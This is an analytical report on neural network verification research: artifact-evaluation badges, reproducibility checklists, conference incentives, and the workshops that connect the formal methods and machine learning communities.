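An artifact is the software, data or other digital material behind a paper. TACAS has organized artifact evaluations since 2018. The procedure in CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* guidelines for 2026 is typical:

1. Within ten days of hearing that CAV has accepted their paper, the authors submit an archive. It normally contains a virtual machine or a Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, along with instructions and a license.
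2. At least two members of the evaluation committee install the software and run a short "smoke test". They do not check any results yet. If something crashes, the authors have five days to fix it.
3. The members spend about two weeks running the experiments and comparing the results with the paper.
4. The committee decides which badges the paper may display.

CAV advises authors to write instructions that any computer science graduate could follow. If the full experiments take days, authors should provide a representative part that runs in about eight hours on a laptop.

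The badges follow a scheme from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ETAPS defines them as follows:

| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive with a lasting identifier. |
| Functional | The artifact is documented, complete, relevant to the paper's main results, and runs. |
| Reusable | The artifact is also documented and organized well enough for others to adapt it. |
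| Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results in a later study, partly with the authors' artifact. |
| Replicated | Other people obtained the main results in a later study without the authors' artifact. |

CAV and TACAS award only the first three badges. For the Functional badge, TACAS also expects the artifact to reproduce all or nearly all of the key results. An ordinary evaluation cannot earn the Replicated badge, because the committee uses the authors' software. The Available badge concerns storage, and ETAPS notes that even an artifact that partly contradicts the paper can receive it.

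Whether authors must take part in artifact evaluation depends on the conference and the year. CAV's 2025 *Call for Papers* made acceptance of tool papers conditional on their artifacts reaching the Functional level. CAV dropped that condition in 2026. Authors now state at submission whether they plan to provide an artifact, and reviewers see the answer, but the evaluation comes after the acceptance decision and cannot change it.

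For 2026, TACAS still required tool papers and tool demonstrations to be followed by the software two weeks later, and the program committee considered the results of evaluating it before deciding. Software that did not run could therefore lead to the rejection of a tool paper at TACAS but not at CAV. At both conferences, submitting software is optional for research papers and case studies.

### Why a badge does not make a verifier sound

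The Functional badge shows that a committee could run the software and that the output matched the paper. If the paper's answers are wrong, the committee will get the same wrong answers. Suppose a paper had reported that α,β-CROWN proved ten properties of networks with average pooling, when the tool's bound library still mishandled those layers. The evaluators would have run the same program on the same networks, obtained the same ten results and correctly awarded the badge, even if all ten properties were false.

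An older CAV rule came closer to addressing soundness. In 2025, CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* criteria for the Functional badge included whether authors had documented how they tested their tool's correctness, for example by comparing its output with that of other tools. This criterion was useful, but the committee only had to confirm that the documentation existed. A comparison with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling error either, since NeuralSAT used the same library. The 2026 guidelines omit the criterion and refer instead to the ACM criteria, which in the ETAPS version include "appropriate evidence of verification and validation".

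If an artifact contains proofs that a small program can check, the evaluation committee can confirm that the properties hold, as far as it trusts the checker, and not only that the verifier outputs "proved" again. ETAPS mentions machine-checkable proofs as one kind of artifact.

Current neural network verifiers are also awkward to evaluate. Most verifiers in the 2026 competition ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which CAV classes as non-standard hardware, along with quantum computers. According to Ladner and colleagues, five of the top six verifiers also need commercial software (Gurobi or MATLAB) or a closed-source license for the tool itself. CAV suggests that authors replace commercial programs with free ones or leave out the affected experiments. If the results then no longer follow the trends in the paper, the committee cannot award the Functional badge.

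Certified training would be even harder to check. Kaulen and colleagues' search and verification for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 1,550 hours, and eight hours is half a percent of that. A committee could instead rerun the verifier on the finished weights. At the limit of 1,000 seconds per image, eight hours might cover as few as 28 images. This would check some of the certificates, but not the claim that one training method is better than another.

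### Checklists and code at machine learning conferences

NeurIPS requires every author to complete a checklist about reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact. According to the checklist guidelines, it rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. One question is whether the paper gives the details needed to understand its results, such as the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. Reviewers can use the answers, but according to the handbook, a "no" is usually not a reason to reject a paper.

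NeurIPS encourages but does not require authors to upload code with the paper, in an anonymous archive of up to 100 megabytes. This is enough for the program but not always for the networks, since 25 million weights in single precision would fill it. Authors should include the code for both training and evaluation, and if others cannot run it, explain why. Reviewers do not have to open the archive. NeurIPS warns reviewers who run the code to isolate it from the rest of their computer, because nobody has checked that it is safe.

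ICML makes authors responsible for providing a permanent link if their final paper refers to code or data. ICLR encourages a short statement on reproducibility. Neither policy requires anyone to rerun the experiments.

Volunteers do some of that work after publication. In reproducibility challenges linked to NeurIPS and ICLR, participants, many of them students, choose a paper and test its central claims, using the authors' code or writing their own. A new implementation can be a more demanding test than artifact evaluation because it may reveal that a result depended on an undocumented detail. However, the challenges cover only the papers participants choose, which the conference has already accepted.

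Machine learning conferences disclose more about how a paper was reviewed than about whether anyone ran its code. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion for every accepted paper, and for rejected papers if the authors agree. A reader who doubts a reported certified accuracy can at least see whether a reviewer asked how the authors tuned the baselines.

### Do these checks work?

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a programme that combined a code policy, a checklist and a reproducibility challenge. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. There was no control group, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may explain only part of that rise. The comparison also did not check whether the code worked. Only about a third of reviewers said that the checklist answers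 had helped them evaluate a paper.

Stefan Winter and colleagues published a study in 2022 of artifacts from a decade of software engineering and programming language conferences. They noted that there had been little evidence that artifacts that passed evaluation met people's high expectations. They found that papers with artifacts did not generally get more attention from other researchers. If that holds for neural network verification, authors gain little from earning an optional badge, although the evaluation may still help later users of the software.

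Fewer papers take part when artifact evaluation is voluntary. FMCAD introduced voluntary evaluation in 2025, and 12 of its 27 accepted papers came with artifacts. The share may grow after this first year.

Research on certified training shows the limits of both releasing code and having artifact committees rerun it. Mao and colleagues could find the batch normalization errors because the code was public, but the errors came to light only when somebody rebuilt the methods in a common library. An artifact committee would probably have missed them, because rerunning faulty code reproduces the published numbers.

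The checklist did not prevent poor reporting of tuning either. It asks how authors chose their settings, yet Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers on certified training do not disclose what their authors tuned for. (Many of those papers appeared at conferences other than NeurIPS, so this is only indirect evidence about the checklist.)

### Did incentives produce the split?

The argument from incentives is that formal methods conferences reward tools and guarantees, machine learning conferences reward better scores on known benchmarks, and researchers produce what their conferences reward. If all three claims are true, the communities would have grown apart even if their members had started with the same interests.

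Tool papers made up 30 percent of accepted papers at CAV in 2025 and 26 percent in 2026, so researchers there can earn a publication by building and maintaining a program. But none of these conferences publishes the number of tool papers it rejected, so the figures don't show whether tool papers are easier to publish than other papers.

There is less evidence that formal methods conferences reward guarantees. CAV lists correctness first among its criteria, but ICML also asks whether proofs are correct. CAV does not require verifiers to produce checkable proofs or account for rounding, and it published nnenum, whose developers knowingly chose faster floating-point arithmetic. The demand for soundness seems to come more from reviewers' expectations than from written rules. Formal methods researchers were building sound tools for ordinary software long before neural network verification, so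 their conferences may reward such tools because the community already valued them.

The written rules of machine learning conferences give almost no support to the premise that they reward better benchmark numbers. None of the criteria at NeurIPS or ICML mentions beating earlier results. ICML tells reviewers that a paper can be original without a new method, for instance by giving new insight into existing ones. NeurIPS reminds its area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, that new approaches "can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results".

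Organizers probably say this because some reviewers do hold weak results against a new idea. The same passage in the handbook says that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment, which suggests that practice differs from the rules. Mao's and Kaulen's teams describe habits that suggest the same, such as copying rivals' results and using the test set to choose settings. These habits make most sense if authors believe that a higher certified accuracy will help their paper.

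But machine learning conferences also published the papers in which Zombori's and Szász's teams fooled verifiers, and Duong and colleagues' work on checking proofs, though none of these raised anyone's certified accuracy. These examples show that such work can be accepted, but not that it has the same chance as a paper with a record score. Many reviews are public, so someone could test this by counting how often reviewers of certified robustness papers ask for better numbers and checking what happens to those papers.

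There is some evidence for the third premise, that researchers respond. The rise in shared code after NeurIPS changed its policy is consistent with it, and so is the α,β-CROWN team's publication record. The verifier is one program, but most of the seven papers behind it present a new algorithm or an extension of one. A group would divide its work this way if its conferences had no place for a paper about the whole program.

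However, authors may choose a conference to suit a finished paper instead of shaping their research to suit a conference. It is hard to tell which happened when a group publishes in both communities. Singh and colleagues published DeepZ at NeurIPS and DeepPoly, a closely related verifier, at POPL. The NeuralSAT group has published at both CAV and NeurIPS. One of the seven papers behind α,β-CROWN, on branch and bound for nonlinear functions other than ReLU, appeared at TACAS in 2025.

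The main rival explanation is that the two communities had different problems and backgrounds. Katz and colleagues had to assess finished aircraft networks, while Wong and Kolter could train their own classifier, so they needed different methods whatever their conferences rewarded. Background matters too, since someone who has spent years on logic solvers will probably see a network as a set of constraints. But some groups publish on both sides, so background is not an absolute barrier.

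The two communities were working on different problems, which explains how the split began better than incentives do, because the first papers on each side already had different aims. Incentives are a more convincing explanation for why some habits lasted. Competition for publication explains why researchers undertuned their rivals' methods, unlike an engineer's need to assess a fixed network.

CAV's rule change could be a better test of whether researchers respond to rules. CAV no longer requires an artifact for a tool paper to be accepted, while the authors, the field and the kind of paper are much the same as in 2025. If most tool papers still come with an artifact, the old rule mainly required what authors would have done anyway. If the share falls to around FMCAD's 44 percent, the rule was the reason many of them submitted one. The drop in accepted tool papers from 24 to 21 cannot settle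 this, because CAV also changed what a tool paper has to contain.

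## Workshops and symposia that bring the two groups together

Researchers in both communities mostly travel to their own conferences. Since 2018, some of them have organized smaller meetings to bring the two groups together, usually next to a large conference so that people who are already there can attend. The main ones are:

| Meeting | Years | Alongside | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMLAS | 2018–2023 | CAV | Formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning |
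| AAAI spring symposium | 2019 | – | Verification of neural networks |
| WFVML | 2022–2023 | ICML | Formal verification of machine learning |
| SAIV | since 2024 | CAV | Formal methods for AI, and AI for formal methods |
| VerifAI | 2025–2026 | ICLR | Generative AI and verification tools |

### FoMLAS and the 2019 symposium

In *CFP*, Katz (2019) announced the second workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) and asked whether anyone could explain why a drone turned right, or be certain that a self-driving car would never accelerate towards a pedestrian. The goal was to discuss how formal methods could help with such questions. Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska gave the same goal for 2021 in *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. FoMLAS was therefore more a formal methods workshop about machine learning than a meeting of two fields.

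The workshop nevertheless grew steadily. Amir, Isac and colleagues (2023) write in *Editor's Preface* that it was held with CAV every year from 2018 and lasted two days from 2022. Guy Katz, who co-developed Reluplex, and Nina Narodytska of VMware Research helped organize at least four of the six editions.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a more ambitious meeting at Stanford in March 2019. Clark Barrett, another of Reluplex's authors, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London chaired it. In its call, AAAI (2019) complained that researchers were publishing results in several separate communities, including formal verification, security and AI, and hoped to "help bridge these interdisciplinary divides". The meeting accepted papers that had already appeared elsewhere.

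The programme for AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019) included work from both communities. Both invited talks dealt with questions machine learning researchers were asking. Suman Jana of Columbia University spoke about training verifiably robust networks, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of DeepMind spoke about how tight and scalable verification could become. One session on tools included Marabou, by Katz and colleagues, and RecurJac, a method for bounding how fast a network's output can change. RecurJac came from a machine learning team that included Huan Zhang, who also worked on CROWN.

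The three days ended with a discussion of benchmark formats. Barrett and Armando Tacchella, who had helped verify the robot-arm network in 2010, agreed to lead an effort to collect test problems in a standard format. The first verification competition followed at CAV in 2020. The VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, describes the symposium as the competition's foundation.

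### Two years at ICML

The Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning (WFVML) was held at a machine learning conference. Its 2022 programme at ICML had six invited talks and 23 other contributions, several of them on topics that hardly appeared at FoMLAS. De Palma, Bunel and others spoke about training networks with interval bounds so that branch and bound could certify them. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein, who work in machine learning, presented a poster on making randomized smoothing sound in floating-point arithmetic. Stanley Bak and Dung Tran, from the formal methods side, presented one in which they argued that an early ACAS Xu network was unsafe.

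Jana presented "Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound" to both communities in the same summer, first at WFVML and then at FoMLAS.

WFVML returned to ICML in 2023 with ten organizers. *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* announced eight invited speakers and described the organizers as including pioneers of machine learning verification. The organizers then proposed a third edition for NeurIPS 2024, but the workshop does not appear to have taken place. According to the proposal (WFVML, 2024), people who verify machine learning systems and people who use machine learning to verify ordinary software had limited interaction because they had different audiences "and, thus, conferences of choice".

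### How SAIV can be both ninth and third

In 2024 FoMLAS merged with a smaller workshop, WOLVERINE, to form the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV). WOLVERINE's *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* had described the challenge as getting the two fields to "speak a common language", which in practice meant expressing correctness properties in a form that both could use. The 2022 programme consisted of an hour-long keynote, an hour of short talks, and an hour in which each short-talk speaker hosted a round table (WOLVERINE, 2022).

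SAIV's organizers count from the first FoMLAS in 2018, which makes the 2024 meeting the seventh and the 2026 meeting the ninth. The publisher, Springer, counts only meetings held under the SAIV name, so the 2026 proceedings are those of the "Third International Symposium". The 2025 volume has "Second" on its cover, but Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, introduce it as the proceedings of the eighth meeting.

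Springer had already published the FoMLAS papers from 2022 before the name changed, although EasyChair, a service for running conferences, published the 2023 proceedings. The table combines figures from Isac, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *Software Verification and Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*; Amir and colleagues; Giacobbe and Lukina; the contents list of the *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024* (2024); and Springer's description of *AI Verification* (2026).

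| Meeting | Submitted | Accepted | Papers in the proceedings | Competition papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMLAS 2022 | 17 | 17 | 8 | – |
| FoMLAS 2023 | – | 14 | 6 | – |
| SAIV 2024 | – | – | 9 | – |
| SAIV 2025 | 28 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| SAIV 2026 | 34 | 17 | 17 | 4 |

(The 2026 figure for submissions may include the competition papers. The 2025 figure does not.)

SAIV has grown faster than the last two rows show. The 13 papers from 2025 include four extended abstracts, a category for unfinished work that the 2026 call dropped. Without them, the number of papers rose from nine in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The meeting has also become more selective. FoMLAS accepted every submission in 2022, while SAIV accepted about half in 2026. It is still small compared with CAV, which received more than nine times as many submissions in 2026.

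### VerifAI and the AAAI tutorial

After WFVML's last edition, the next workshop to bring verification to a large machine learning conference was VerifAI, held at ICLR in April 2025 and again in April 2026. Its subject differs from WFVML's. VerifAI (2025) describes the workshop as a meeting point between generative AI, such as large language models, and tools such as theorem provers and satisfiability solvers. The special theme in 2025 was code written by language models, and the organizers asked, for example, how program analysis could make that code safer.

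Certified robustness is at best a marginal topic at VerifAI. Researchers there mostly want to check a model's outputs one at a time, such as a proof or a program, rather than its behaviour over a whole ball of inputs. The two fields share some tools and researchers, but someone could attend VerifAI for two years without learning about topics in certified robustness such as why interval bounds are loose.

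VNN-COMP's organizers ran a four-hour tutorial, which they called a lab, at the AAAI conference in Singapore on 21 January 2026. The first half covered the background, the rules and earlier results. In the second half, participants could try out verifiers and learn how to submit a benchmark or enter a tool. This removes a practical obstacle for machine learning researchers who have an interesting network but may not know how to write its properties in the competition's format.

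### Ways to take part

A researcher who presents a new result at a workshop may have trouble publishing it later at a larger conference. SAIV's organizers address this by accepting presentation-only papers, which describe work that has appeared or will appear elsewhere and are left out of the proceedings. FoMLAS already had this category in 2019. In SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026), the organizers say they accept these papers because relevant papers "are dispersed across many conferences" and a visit to SAIV should give a broad picture of the latest research.

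This is probably SAIV's most useful format for machine learning researchers, because they can present a NeurIPS paper to verification experts without writing anything new. They still have to pay for a second trip and get no second publication. It is also hard to tell who uses the format, since the proceedings leave out papers presented this way and Giacobbe and Lukina do not count them.

VerifAI also allows recently published papers and has no formal proceedings. P-AI-FM, a workshop on formal methods and AI at AAAI 2026, accepted papers from venues including CAV, TACAS, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR if the authors added a short explanation of how the work related to the workshop.

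SAIV introduced benchmark and case-study papers in 2025. Its *CfP—The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2025) asked for practical evaluations, real applications and lessons from deploying safety-critical systems. The following year's call also invited authors to propose a challenge to the SAIV community. This gives people who have a neural network but no verifier a reason to attend. In the first year, only one of the 13 papers was a case study.

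The 2026 symposium also had a track for papers based on submissions to CAV or three other conferences on logic and reasoning (IJCAR, KR and SAT). All four were part of that year's Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), a joint event that also included SAIV. The deadline was 1 May, two weeks after CAV's decisions, so a group with a rejected CAV paper had time to revise it. The track makes SAIV more convenient for formal methods researchers, but anyone with a rejected ICML paper had to use the ordinary deadline in March.

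Since 2025, VNN-COMP teams have been able to publish peer-reviewed papers of four to six pages in SAIV's proceedings. The rules in VNN-COMP (2026) cover papers on both tools and benchmarks. In a tool paper, the team must identify the exact version of the software and say whether and how it changed the settings for the competition. Readers can then see some of the tuning that would otherwise be hidden in configuration files. Teams may still submit a full paper on the same tool to SAIV, CAV or another conference.

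A competition paper gives a machine learning group a short refereed publication about a program, which NeurIPS does not offer. But few of the teams and benchmark proposers have written one, and the 2026 proceedings contain only four. The VNN-COMP organizers' page for 2025 says that teams participate remotely and are welcome at SAIV but not required to attend, so two developers can compete for years without meeting.

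### Who took part

The people who run FoMLAS and SAIV come overwhelmingly from formal methods and neighbouring fields such as automated reasoning. SAIV (2024) lists seven chairs, including all four chairs of the next two editions. Only a few of its 37 programme committee members are known mainly for work in machine learning or security. They include Jana and Kaidi Xu, who both worked on Beta-CROWN, and Linyi Li, who co-wrote the *SoK* survey of certified robustness.

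The authors were also a fairly close circle. Of the 17 talks that EasyChair lists for FoMLAS 2022, nine had Katz or Ekaterina Komendantskaya as an author. Both helped select the programme, but the workshop accepted every submission, so this gave them no advantage. Among the other eight talks was a paper on self-correcting networks whose authors included Matt Fredrikson, later one of the researchers behind LipNeXt. None of the nine papers in the 2024 proceedings has a title about certified training or randomized smoothing.

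SAIV's invited speakers have become more varied. Most of the six in 2025 worked in formal methods or programming languages. The five in 2026 included Sara Magliacane, who studies causality in machine learning, and Lenka Tětková, whose talk was about interpreting and steering what happens inside a network (Tětková, 2026, *announcement SAIV 2026*). The organizers evidently looked beyond their own field, but they invited people from other parts of machine learning rather than from the groups that train certifiable classifiers, who would have the most to discuss with people who build verifiers.

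Participation in the other direction is easier to count. The next table shows how many contributions to the machine learning workshops, excluding invited talks, had at least one author who had chaired or served on the committee for FoMLAS in 2019 or 2022, or SAIV in 2024. The figures come from the ICML programme for 2022, ICML's *Afternoon Poster Session* for 2023, *VerifAI* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues) and *VerifAI-2* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2026).

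| Workshop | Contributions | With a FoMLAS or SAIV committee member |
|---|---|---|
| WFVML 2022 | 23 | 5 |
| WFVML 2023, afternoon posters only | 11 | 3 |
| VerifAI 2025 | 27 | 8 |
| VerifAI 2026 | 33 | 4 |

Overall, 20 of the 94 contributions had such an author, which is more contact than one would expect from the complaints about a divide. However, three people account for 12 of the 15 in the last three rows: Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois, Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich. All three already published in more than one community. Singh and Vechev worked on DeepPoly and DeepZ. Solar-Lezama, who studies how computers can write programs, helped to organize VerifAI in 2026 and gave the keynote at SAIV three months later. The workshops clearly gave these three more places to meet others, but it is much less clear that they led anyone else to visit regularly.

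The measure is crude. It misses formal methods researchers who never served on those committees, such as Christopher Brix, a VNN-COMP organizer with a paper at VerifAI 2025. It also counts a paper on code generation as contact between the communities, even if the paper has nothing to do with robustness.

Location probably matters too. FoMLAS and SAIV have always met alongside CAV, so formal methods researchers can attend by staying a few more days, while machine learning researchers have to make a special trip. WFVML reversed this for two years, but since then the main regular meeting on neural network verification has again required a special trip for machine learning researchers.

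### Did any of this change how people work?

Organizers usually report submissions, talks and posters, none of which shows that anyone did something differently afterwards. Better evidence would be:

- a standard that researchers agreed at a meeting and that both communities then used
- joint papers by people from different communities who had not worked together before they met there
- a habit, such as checking proofs or reporting timeouts, that spread faster among people who attended than among similar people who did not

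There is good evidence that the two communities share a standard. The 2019 symposium ended with a discussion of benchmark formats, and by 2023 FoMLAS had a paper on VNN-LIB, a common language for describing networks and their properties. The abstract in EasyChair's *Papers with Abstracts* (2023) presents VNN-LIB together with CoCoNet, a program that converts other formats. Verifiers from both communities now read VNN-LIB files, and Kaulen's benchmark of networks from certified training also uses the competition's format.

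The people involved, the dates and the competition's own account of its history all link VNN-COMP to the symposium, which makes this the most convincing case of a meeting that changed practice. The symposium may not be the only cause, though. Its organizers took the idea for their library from SMT-LIB, a similar one for logic solvers, and VNN-COMP's organizers modelled the contest partly on one for physical control systems, so someone might have created neural network versions anyway.

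FoMLAS 2022 may have led to a new collaboration. Omri Isac, Katz and others presented their work on making Marabou produce proofs, and Remi Desmartin, Grant Passmore and Komendantskaya presented a separate project on representing neural networks in the theorem prover Imandra. Desmartin and Isac later combined the two projects in the paper on a verified checker, written in Imandra, for Marabou's proofs. The timing fits this explanation, but Isac, Katz and Komendantskaya all served on the workshop's committee and may have planned the work elsewhere. Both groups come from formal methods, so even if the workshop did connect them, it connected people within one community.

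Comparable cases of exchange between the two communities are harder to find. Mark Müller, who developed SABR, helped run the 2022 competition, presented its results at FoMLAS with Brix and later advised on the WFVML proposal. This is what the organizers wanted, but he seems to have become involved through the competition, and his group already published in both communities.

Nobody seems to have compared attendees with non-attendees to see whether the meetings changed anyone's habits. In October 2024, after seven summers of FoMLAS and SAIV and two of WFVML, Urban was still describing minimal dialogue between the two communities. That is only one researcher's impression, and the gap might have been wider without the meetings.

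WFVML would allow a better test, because it met at ICML for two years and then stopped, and its programmes name most of the presenters. Someone could check whether these presenters cited formal methods researchers or wrote papers with them more often after 2022 than similar ICML authors did, and whether any difference faded after 2023. People who attend such a workshop are probably already more interested in the other field, so the comparison would have to account for their earlier publications. Each workshop had only a few dozen contributions, so the comparison could detect only a fairly large effect.
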